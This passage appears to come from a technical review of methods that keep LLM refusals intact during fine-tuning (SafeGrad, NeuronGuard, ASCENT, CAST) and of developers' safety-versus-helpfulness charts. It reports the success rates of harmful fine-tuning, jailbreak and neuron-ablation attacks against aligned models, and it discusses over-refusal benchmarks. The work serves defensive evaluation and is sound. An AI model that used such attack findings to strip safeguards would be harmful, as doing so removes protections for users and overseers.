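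Fine-tuning seems to override refusals without erasing what produces them. After the 100-example training, ten safety examples brought attack success back to zero. For the second model, starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut attack success from 85.7% to 34.9%. Knowledge that a model has been trained to forget often returns just as easily.

A common explanation for why fine-tuning weakens safety is that the user's data produces gradients that conflict with it. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples that each of two existing ranking methods rated least conflicting. For the second model, attack success was 54% or 62%, depending on the ranking, compared with 83% for random examples. For the third model, one ranking led to higher attack success than random examples, 71% against 63%. Choosing low-conflict examples therefore helps somewhat but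 doesn't preserve safety. The rankings score examples one at a time, though, so conflict could still arise during training.

### SafeGrad's update

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses fine-tuning on user data that may include harmful examples. The user loss is the ordinary training loss on that data, and the alignment loss uses a small trusted set of harmful prompts, 100 by default. The stated aim is to find "a Pareto optimal solution for both objectives", but the paper has no theorem showing that SafeGrad reaches one.

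Let g_u be the gradient of the user loss and g_a the gradient of the alignment loss. If g_u·g_a is negative, SafeGrad replaces g_u with

g_u′ = g_u − (g_u·g_a / ‖g_a‖²) g_a.

Otherwise, g_u′ equals g_u. In both cases, the parameters move against g_u′ + ρg_a, where the weight ρ is normally 1. Since the dot product of g_u′ and g_a is never negative, the alignment loss falls at a rate of at least ρ‖g_a‖², to first order.

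The alignment loss is the KL divergence between the original model's next-word probabilities and the current model's, measured on the trusted prompts. This loss compares the probabilities of all possible next words, whereas training on fixed refusals would teach only the words in those refusals.

This loss is at its minimum of zero before fine-tuning starts, so the starting model is already weakly Pareto optimal and MGDA would not update it. EUPMU was designed to avoid this problem. SafeGrad does update the model, but its first step follows only the user's gradient, whatever the data contains.

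In a one-parameter example, the user loss is ½(x − 1)², the alignment loss is ½x², and training starts at x = 0. Every point from 0 to 1 is Pareto optimal. The first step increases x, and from then on the gradients point in opposite directions. The projection removes the whole user gradient, and the alignment gradient pulls x back towards 0. SafeGrad ends up at a Pareto optimal model that has learned nothing of the user's task. Real networks have many directions that barely affect the alignment loss, and SafeGrad relies on these to learn the task.

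### How well SafeGrad protects refusals

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples, some harmful and the rest from a task of classifying text as positive or negative. The table compares SafeGrad with ordinary fine-tuning and SafeInstr, which mixes safety examples into the user's data. All figures are percentages.

| Harmful share of data | Attack success: ordinary | Attack success: SafeInstr | Attack success: SafeGrad | Task accuracy: ordinary | Task accuracy: SafeGrad |
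|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34.9 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| 10 | 51.0 | 16.7 | 3.9 | 94.2 | 93.6 |
| 15 | 53.0 | 24.2 | 4.3 | 94.5 | 93.9 |
| 20 | 54.1 | 32.7 | 4.4 | 94.4 | 93.5 |
| 25 | 53.8 | 37.5 | 4.2 | 94.0 | 93.9 |

With SafeGrad, attack success hardly changes as the harmful share of the fine-tuning data grows, and SafeGrad lowers accuracy by less than one point. Results were similar on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

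It is less clear how much of this is due to the projection. With 25% harmful data, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients was only −0.05, so the projection removes a component one-twentieth as long as the user gradient. The choice of alignment loss matters too. With 20% harmful data, attack success was 11.7% for a version of SafeGrad trained on fixed refusals and 4.4% for the KL version. The main comparisons don't include a weighted sum of the user loss and the KL loss without projection, which would separate the two effects. SafeInstr is a poor substitute for that comparison because its 100 safety examples among 1,000 others get little weight, while SafeGrad uses a full batch of safety examples at every step.

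On purely harmless data, Yi and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.02, which means the gradients did not conflict. The projection would then do little, and the alignment loss would have to prevent the kind of collapse that Guo and colleagues found.

### Which gradient to project

Projecting only one gradient protects the objective whose gradient stays unchanged. Suppose g₁ has length 1, g₂ has length 3 and the angle between them is 120 degrees, so their dot product is −1.5. Projecting g₁ gives g₁ + g₂/6. Adding g₂ makes the update g₁ + (7/6)g₂. Its dot product with g₁ is 1 − 1.75 = −0.75, so the first objective gets worse.

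| Update | Rate at which loss 1 falls | Rate at which loss 2 falls |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | −0.5 | 7.5 |
| Only g₁ projected | −0.75 | 9 |
| Only g₂ projected | 1 | 5.25 |
| Both projected, as in PCGrad | 0.75 | 6.75 |

For the first objective, projecting only its own gradient is worse than not projecting at all.

SafeGrad protects safety by projecting the user gradient. The user loss can still rise, but when the cosine between the user and alignment gradients is −0.05, this would require an alignment gradient about 20 times as long as the user gradient.

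*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) chooses at random which gradient to project whenever the user and safety gradients conflict. It is meant to resist both jailbreaks (prompts written to get past refusals) and attacks that switch off the neurons responsible for refusing. During training, it switches off the neurons that seem most important for safety and teaches the model to refuse without them.

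NeuronGuard claims that the projection ensures that the two objectives "always make progress in mutually non-opposing directions". The two vectors it adds are at right angles after a conflict, but an objective makes progress only if their sum has a positive dot product with its original gradient. If safety had the shorter gradient in the example, the safety loss would rise whenever the draw picked the safety gradient for projection. Averaged over the two possible draws, the safety loss would fall at a rate of 0.125. If the user gradient had length 4 instead of 3, the safety loss would rise even on average. NeuronGuard's theorem gives an upper bound on the success of neuron attacks and doesn't cover the projection.

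The random choice worked well in the experiments. Gao and colleagues compared three ways of combining the gradients on the same positive-or-negative task, using a Llama model.

| Combination | Task accuracy (%) | Success of neuron attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 59 | 80 |
| Both projected | 66 | 22 |
| One projected at random | 92 | 4 |

Of these rules, only projecting both gradients has a first-order guarantee for both objectives, yet it did much worse than the random rule. The plain sum scored 59%, not far above guessing, while SafeInstr reached 94% on this task with a similar Llama model in Yi and colleagues' tests. NeuronGuard's more demanding safety loss may explain some of that gap, but the plain sum may also have needed different settings.

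### Drift over many steps

A step can be neutral for safety to first order and still do a little damage. Suppose the safety loss is ½r², where r is the distance from some ideal point. Its gradient points straight away from that point. By Pythagoras, a step of length s at right angles to the gradient changes r² to r² + s². After n steps from a distance of 1, the loss is

½(1 + ns²).

After 1,000 steps of length 0.1, the loss has risen from 0.5 to 5.5, although every step was neutral to first order. With 2,000 steps of half the length, which cover the same total distance, the loss reaches 3. Smaller steps reduce the drift, but it disappears only in the limit as step length goes to zero.

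SafeGrad counters this kind of drift by adding the alignment gradient as well as projecting the user gradient. In the example, suppose the step size is 0.01, ρ is 1 and the projected user gradient has length 10. The sideways movement is still 0.1 per step, but the alignment gradient also shrinks r by 1% per step. The loss then settles at about 0.25 rather than growing as it would with projection alone.

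Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, describe another kind of drift, which occurs even with infinitely small steps. It affects methods that identify the safety-sensitive directions once and then keep the updates at right angles to them. The user gradient g may start out harmless and then turn, because it changes as the parameters move. After a short training time t, the parameters have moved by approximately

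−tg + ½t²Hg,

where H is the matrix of the user loss's second derivatives. If Hg points partly along the sensitive directions, movement along them grows as t². Springer and colleagues conclude that the safety loss must grow at least as fast as t⁴ early in training, and they call the damage "structurally inevitable" under their conditions.

The result about movement is sound, but the conclusion about the safety loss doesn't follow, because the safe region may curve the same way as the path. Take a safety loss of ½(y − x²)² and a user loss of −x − 2xy + ⅔x³, starting at (0, 0). The conditions hold because only the y direction is sensitive at the start, the user gradient has no y component there, and Hg points along y. With infinitely small steps, training follows the curve y = x². Movement along y grows as t², as predicted, but the safety loss stays at zero.

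This kind of drift is therefore a real risk but not a certainty. Springer and colleagues could not measure Hg in language models because it requires too much computation, but they measured how far each fine-tuning run moved the parameters along the directions that were sensitive at the start. This measure mostly separated dangerous datasets from benign ones with full fine-tuning, but not with LoRA. Their criticism of fixed directions also applies less to SafeGrad, because it recomputes its alignment gradient at every step.

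### What is optimal in ASCENT

*ASCENT* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recomputes a safety gradient periodically because doing so at every step takes a lot of computation. The paper calls its method "first-order optimal", which refers to two separate results.

The first concerns calibration, a step that directly raises a safety score. Every 16 training steps, ASCENT estimates the gradient of this score from 50 harmful prompts, using a safety classifier to judge the model's answers. It then changes each selected weight matrix. This change gives the largest first-order gain in estimated safety of any change with rank at most 32 and size within a fixed limit.

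The second result concerns the steps that learn the user's task. ASCENT measures how far the proposed update moves along each of the 32 directions used for calibration. It keeps movements that help safety and shrinks each harmful movement c to

c / (1 + λw²),

where w is the importance of that direction and the squares of the 32 importances add up to one. This is optimal in the sense that it minimises the distance from the original update plus a penalty that Qi and colleagues chose. With their setting of λ = 1, a harmful movement shrinks by at most half. If all 32 directions were equally important, each harmful movement would shrink by only 3%.

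The modified step can therefore still reduce safety. The theory guarantees only that, to first order, the modified step is no worse for safety than the unmodified one. Neither result implies Pareto optimality.

Recalibration limits drift by replacing outdated directions. Qi and colleagues compared the safety gradient's main components before and after 16 steps of task training, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The score stayed above 0.8 for all 16 combinations of model and task. More frequent calibration made the models safer but worse at the task. In a test on summarising dialogues, averaged over four models, the results were:

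| Steps between calibrations | Summary score | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 43.1 | 8.3 |
| 16 | 45.4 | 11.1 |
| 24 | 45.5 | 15.8 |

They also checked how well the first-order estimates predict real changes in safety. For changes of the size ASCENT uses, the predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's judgements on prompts not used in the estimates. At twice that size, the correlation fell to 0.68. This is evidence that the approximation is reasonable for a single calibration, but it doesn't bound the error over a whole run.

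ASCENT uses safety data throughout training, which alone could explain its good results. To test this, Qi and colleagues gave two simpler methods the same harmful prompts, calibration schedule and limit on the size of each change. The table shows the difference in points from ordinary fine-tuning, averaged over two models and four tasks.

| Method | Task score | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Full safety gradient, ordinary task steps | −12.7 | −15.5 |
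| ASCENT's calibration, ordinary task steps | −6.6 | −13.6 |
| ASCENT | +0.9 | −24.4 |

Access to safety data therefore doesn't explain ASCENT's lead, but the theory doesn't explain the higher task scores either. The last two methods differ only in that ASCENT weakens parts of the task update, which would not normally raise the task score by 7.5 points.

ASCENT's models were also safer than the originals in all 16 settings. For example, after training on maths problems, the success rate of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 24% to 9.5%, and the model's accuracy rose from 82.4% to 86.6%. However, Qi and colleagues left out the safety benchmark's 100 harmless prompts, so the test doesn't measure whether the models had started to refuse harmless requests.

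### Training only some attention heads

*Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the reverse problem of adding safety training without losing other abilities. Its method, CAST, works on attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that determine which earlier words influence the current one. It gives each head a conflict score that is high if the safety and utility gradients oppose each other there and the model's general abilities depend on that head more than its refusals do. CAST then trains only the quarter of heads with the lowest scores.

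According to the paper, CAST combined with PCGrad "consistently dominates the frontier across all models". The average scores (higher is better for all of them) don't support this.

| Heads trained with PCGrad | Llama: ability | Llama: safety | Qwen: ability | Qwen: safety | Mistral: ability | Mistral: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 59.71 | 89.76 | 74.14 | 77.04 | 38.59 | 58.94 |
| Random quarter | 60.21 | 89.82 | 57.72 | 74.63 | 35.76 | 65.86 |
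| Highest-conflict quarter | 61.99 | 91.40 | 55.66 | 77.29 | 34.91 | 68.55 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter (CAST) | 64.80 | 89.65 | 74.17 | 80.38 | 36.52 | 65.37 |

CAST dominates all three alternatives on Qwen, though it beats training every head by only 0.03 points of ability. On Llama it has the lowest safety score of the four, and on Mistral each alternative beats it on one of the two measures, so it dominates none of them on either model. No alternative dominates CAST on any of the three models, so it is on the empirical front for all of them. That is a weaker claim than the paper's, but the results can still be attractive. On Llama, for instance, CAST scores five points higher on ability than training all the heads and only 0.11 points lower on safety.

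Without PCGrad, CAST dominates two of the three alternatives on Llama, two on Qwen and none on Mistral. Cai and colleagues also acknowledge that they compute the conflict scores once, before training, and that the conflicts may move to other heads later.

### Refusals outside the alignment set

SafeGrad's first-order guarantee covers the average loss on its alignment prompts, which can improve while some refusals get weaker. Suppose the loss gradient is (1, 2) for refusing to help with weapons and (1, −2) for refusing to help with fraud. Their average is (1, 0). A user gradient of (0, 3) doesn't conflict with this average, so SafeGrad doesn't change it and steps against the sum of the two, (1, 3). This step lowers the weapons loss at a rate of 7 but raises the fraud loss at a rate of 5.

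In practice, even the guarantee for the average is approximate, because SafeGrad's experiments, like MUNBa's, use small batches and an optimiser that changes the update's direction.

SafeGrad offers no guarantee for kinds of request that are missing from the alignment set. Training may still preserve the model's refusals of those requests if they depend on the same parameters as the refusals in the set, but only testing can show whether it does. Yi and colleagues' main tests provide little evidence on this because their alignment prompts, harmful training examples and test prompts all came from the same dataset, BeaverTails.

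The tests of NeuronGuard and ASCENT are more informative. Gao and colleagues trained NeuronGuard on BeaverTails prompts and tested it on a different benchmark with five kinds of jailbreak, none of which succeeded more than 3% of the time. Qi and colleagues tested ASCENT's maths-trained models on a second set of harmful prompts and against four kinds of jailbreak. The average attack success rate was 10.5%, down from 44.8% for the original models.

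## Developers' charts of safety against helpfulness

AI companies also make Pareto claims about their own models, usually based on test scores instead of theorems. A company scores several models for safety and helpfulness, plots each as a point, and reports that its new model is better on both measures or has moved the Pareto front outwards.

### Constitutional AI

An early chart of this kind came from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes training chatbots to be harmless without human judgements of harm. Instead, a language model compared pairs of answers using 16 written principles. People still judged which answers were more helpful.

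Crowdworkers then talked to two models at a time and picked the better answer at each step. From 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, Bai and colleagues calculated Elo ratings for 24 snapshots (saved versions) of the models. Elo ratings are relative. A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of their comparisons.

The chart shows the largest models at successive stages of reinforcement learning and labels the constitutional models "Pareto Improvement". According to the caption, these models become "less harmful at a given level of helpfulness". In a later memo, Anthropic (2023) describes them as "both more helpful and more harmless than standard RLHF". That is a stronger claim, because the caption's claim could hold even if a rival were more helpful than every constitutional model and therefore undominated. The paper says harmlessness improved "without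 a great cost" to helpfulness, which suggests that some helpfulness was lost.

The result also depends on the crowdworkers' instructions, which were to prefer an answer that explained its objections over an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The standard model had learned from older judgements that probably rewarded evasion, so the test used different criteria from its training. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this probably lowered its rating. Late in training, the crowdworkers' harmlessness ratings of the standard model fell, but a separate automatic score showed it becoming less harmful.

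### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching its o1 models the text of the company's safety policies and training them to reason about those policies before answering. It reports that o1 "achieves a Pareto improvement on both under- and overrefusals". Its chart compares the o1 models with GPT-4o and other companies' models on two public tests. XSTest measures how often a model answers harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The StrongREJECT score measures safety against the most effective tenth of jailbreak techniques for each prompt.

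OpenAI (2024) gives scores on the same two tests in the o1 system card, a report on the model's safety testing. These scores may differ somewhat from those in the chart.

| Model | StrongREJECT | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 0.924 |
| o1-preview | 0.66 | 0.976 |
| o1 | 0.72 | 0.940 |
| o1-mini | 0.83 | 0.948 |

On these scores, o1 dominates GPT-4o, as claimed. But o1-mini, a smaller and faster model, dominates o1, so o1 is not on the empirical front. The front consists of o1-mini and o1-preview, so the o1 family did advance it.

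o1's lead over GPT-4o is also very uneven. It is huge on StrongREJECT but amounts to only about four answers on XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts. AIMS's *XSTest*, a page from a Stanford lab, lists the test as saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them well.

On prompts that combine text and images, neither model dominates. According to the system card, GPT-4o gave safe answers 99% of the time but answered only 48% of the harmless requests, while o1 scored 96% on both measures. Many developers would choose o1, even though its rate of unsafe answers was roughly four times GPT-4o's.

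### Safe-completions

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) claims improvements in both safety and helpfulness, though it doesn't use the word "Pareto". Its method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, rewards a model for giving as much help as its safety policy allows, instead of only for refusing or complying correctly. Each answer gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is h × s.

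A severe violation therefore earns nothing, however helpful it is. The stated aim is to maximise helpfulness "while strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints", but multiplying helpfulness (h) by safety (s) doesn't strictly enforce those constraints. A borderline answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.5 earns 0.45, more than the 0.4 for a fully safe answer with h = 0.4.

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. In the controlled pair, only the safety training differed. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in architecture, data and general ability, so that comparison can't isolate the effect of the safety training. Human reviewers judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour and rated some pairs of answers as equally helpful.

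| Model | Answers rated safe (%) | Judged more helpful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled: refusal training | 87 | 30 |
| Controlled: safe-completions | 90 | 53 |
| o3 | 85 | 32 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90 | 56 |

In both pairs, the safe-completion model dominates the other. An automatic grader also scored answers to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, but it averaged helpfulness only over the answers it considered safe. This can make a model look more helpful when it has become less helpful. Suppose a model refuses five of ten requests, scoring 1 out of 4 for helpfulness on each, and gives full but unsafe answers to the other five, scoring 4 on each. A new model refuses the same five and gives safe, partial answers to the rest, scoring 3 on each. The average over safe answers, including refusals, rises from 1 to 2, but the average over all answers falls from 2.5 to 2.

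Leaving unsafe answers out of the automatic helpfulness scores is reasonable, since a developer doesn't want to reward that kind of help. But in the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI describes the result as "substantially higher overall helpfulness". The human comparisons support this description better than the automatic scores do, because reviewers compared the helpfulness of all answers, safe or not.

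### Models and settings left out of the chart

An empirical front doesn't cover settings that nobody tried. Training the new model or a baseline with a different learning rate, more data or another weighting of the same losses might have produced a model that dominates those on the chart. It is also easy for a model to reach the front when the chart compares only a few, as all three models did in PAMA's LLaMA-2 test.

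The models' ranking can change with the benchmark or the judge, as RACO's lower win rates with a safety-focused judge showed. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), an outside evaluation, found that the strengths and weaknesses of most models it tested depended on the kind of safety test.

Automatic judges also make mistakes. In *BARC-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents take unsafe actions, the automatic judge agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 90% of the time. Errors that affect every model equally shrink the measured gaps between models, but errors that depend on a model's style can reverse their ranking. Suppose two models give harmful answers to 4% and 6% of prompts. If the judge wrongly flags 3% of the first model's safe answers and makes no other mistakes, the first model's measured rate is 6.9%, so it appears more harmful than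 the second.

Reducing a chart to its hypervolume also requires choosing a reference point. With a reference point of zero on both scores, model B from the start of the report has a larger hypervolume than the more harmful model A. Raising the reference point for helpfulness to 80 reverses the order, giving A a hypervolume of 15 × 70 = 1,050 and B one of 5 × 98 = 490.

### Sampling error

Suppose one model complies with 4% of harmful requests and another with 6%, each tested on 500 prompts. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary with a new sample of prompts, is

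√(0.04 × 0.96/500 + 0.06 × 0.94/500) ≈ 0.0138.

The two-point difference is therefore about 1.5 standard errors. If the models were equally safe, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 15% of the time. The same gap would reach two standard errors with around 950 prompts per model.

Testing both models on the same prompts can make a difference between them easier to detect, because some prompts are hard for every model. Suppose the first model fails on 20 prompts and the second on 30, with 18 in common. Their results differ on only 14 prompts, of which the first model fails on 2 and the second on 12. The difference of 10 failures is about 2.7 standard errors. Readers can do this calculation only if the developer publishes results for each prompt.

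A claim of dominance needs enough data on both axes. If the two XSTest scores are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference between o1 and GPT-4o runs from about 3 points worse for o1 to 6 points better. The data show no sign that o1 refuses more harmless requests than GPT-4o, but they can't rule out a small increase.

Anthropic's chart omits error bars "for clarity", though another chart in the paper includes them. If the harmlessness comparisons were spread evenly, each snapshot was in about 680 of them. Even if its opponents' ratings were known exactly, a snapshot's rating would then have a standard error of about 13 Elo points, so small gaps between neighbouring snapshots are weak evidence of a real difference.

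These calculations cover only the choice of prompts, not the variation between training runs, which might be larger.

### Picking the best checkpoint

Developers save many checkpoints during training and often choose among them by test score. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true harmful-compliance rate of 5%, and a developer tests each on 500 prompts. If their sampling errors are independent, the lowest measured rate will be about 3.3% on average, and the checkpoint with that rate will look safer than the others only by chance. The effect is smaller when checkpoints tend to fail on the same prompts.

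With two axes, luck can create a whole front. If the 20 identical checkpoints also have independent random errors in their helpfulness scores, the expected number of undominated points (ignoring ties) is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20 ≈ 3.6.

The chart would then typically show three or four models on a sloping front, as if the developer had found several trade-offs between safety and helpfulness. Testing more identical checkpoints would also tend to raise the hypervolume.

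To correct this, the developer can choose checkpoints using one set of prompts and report their scores on a separate set. In the example, the chosen checkpoint's expected rate on the new prompts is 5%. Some of the points may no longer be on the front, but the developer should still report them. Choosing different checkpoints after seeing the new scores would bring the problem back.

### Many kinds of harm on one axis

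A single safety score averages over harms that differ greatly in severity. In this invented example, the average improves while the most dangerous category gets worse.

| Kind of request | Prompts | Harmful answers: old model | Harmful answers: new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive messages | 600 | 60 | 24 |
| Fraud | 350 | 21 | 14 |
| Weapons | 50 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 82 (8.2%) | 42 (4.2%) |

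On a chart, the new model appears about twice as safe as the old one, but it helps with 8% of weapons requests, up from 2%. That increase is only three answers and could be chance, which is another reason to test categories of severe harm on more prompts.

The o1 system card has a milder example. From o1-preview to o1, the share of safe answers in a set of toxic conversations rose from 97.1% to 97.9%. Much of the gain came from graphic violence, where unsafe answers fell from 15 to 2 out of 200. For sexual content involving minors, unsafe answers rose from 5 to 6. That change is negligible, but on a harder set of prompts, the safe share in the same category fell from 93.1% to 87.9%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 58 prompts, which would mean a difference of three answers. Because OpenAI published the breakdown, readers can see both the possible decline and how little data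 there is on it.

Yuan and colleagues also report that the safe-completion model in the controlled pair was slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, a decline their overall claim does not reflect. The two models were about equally safe on malicious requests as a whole. They suggest that the extra failures were probably less severe. To check severity more generally, they graded how much harm each unsafe answer could do. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were graded as moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

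Giving each harm its own axis avoids the averaging but makes dominance rarer. In the invented example, the new model would no longer dominate the old one, and the developer would have to decide whether less abuse and fraud justified more help with weapons.

### What charts can prove

Despite these problems, charts have advantages over theorems about training losses. They are based on answers from the finished model, so they reflect the approximations and shortcuts of real training. They can also show that a supposed trade-off was avoidable. If one model really is both safer and more helpful than another, the second was not Pareto optimal among the models its developer could have built, regardless of any theorem about its gradients.

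The controlled safe-completions experiment is good evidence of this kind, since the models had the same architecture and the same amount of safety training. It suggests that refusal-trained models could have been more helpful without being less safe. A chart can refute a claim of Pareto optimality in this way, although it can't prove that a model is optimal.

Outsiders can also repeat a test if its prompts and grading method are public. AIMS provides individual models' responses to XSTest prompts, though the setup differs from the original study's. Outsiders can't rerun the main safe-completions tests because those used private ChatGPT conversations.

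A well-supported chart would come with:

- the exact model versions and system settings, with results before and after safety measures, as *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, recommends
- several settings of each baseline, with a comparable tuning effort for every method
- the number of checkpoints tested, the rule for choosing among them, and scores on prompts not used for the choice
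- intervals for the differences on both axes, and results from repeated training runs where affordable
- the judge's instructions and its rate of agreement with people, separately for each model
- helpfulness averaged over all answers as well as over safe ones
- results for each kind of harm, with enough prompts in the most severe categories
- the prompts and individual grades, or a comparable public test if the prompts must stay private.
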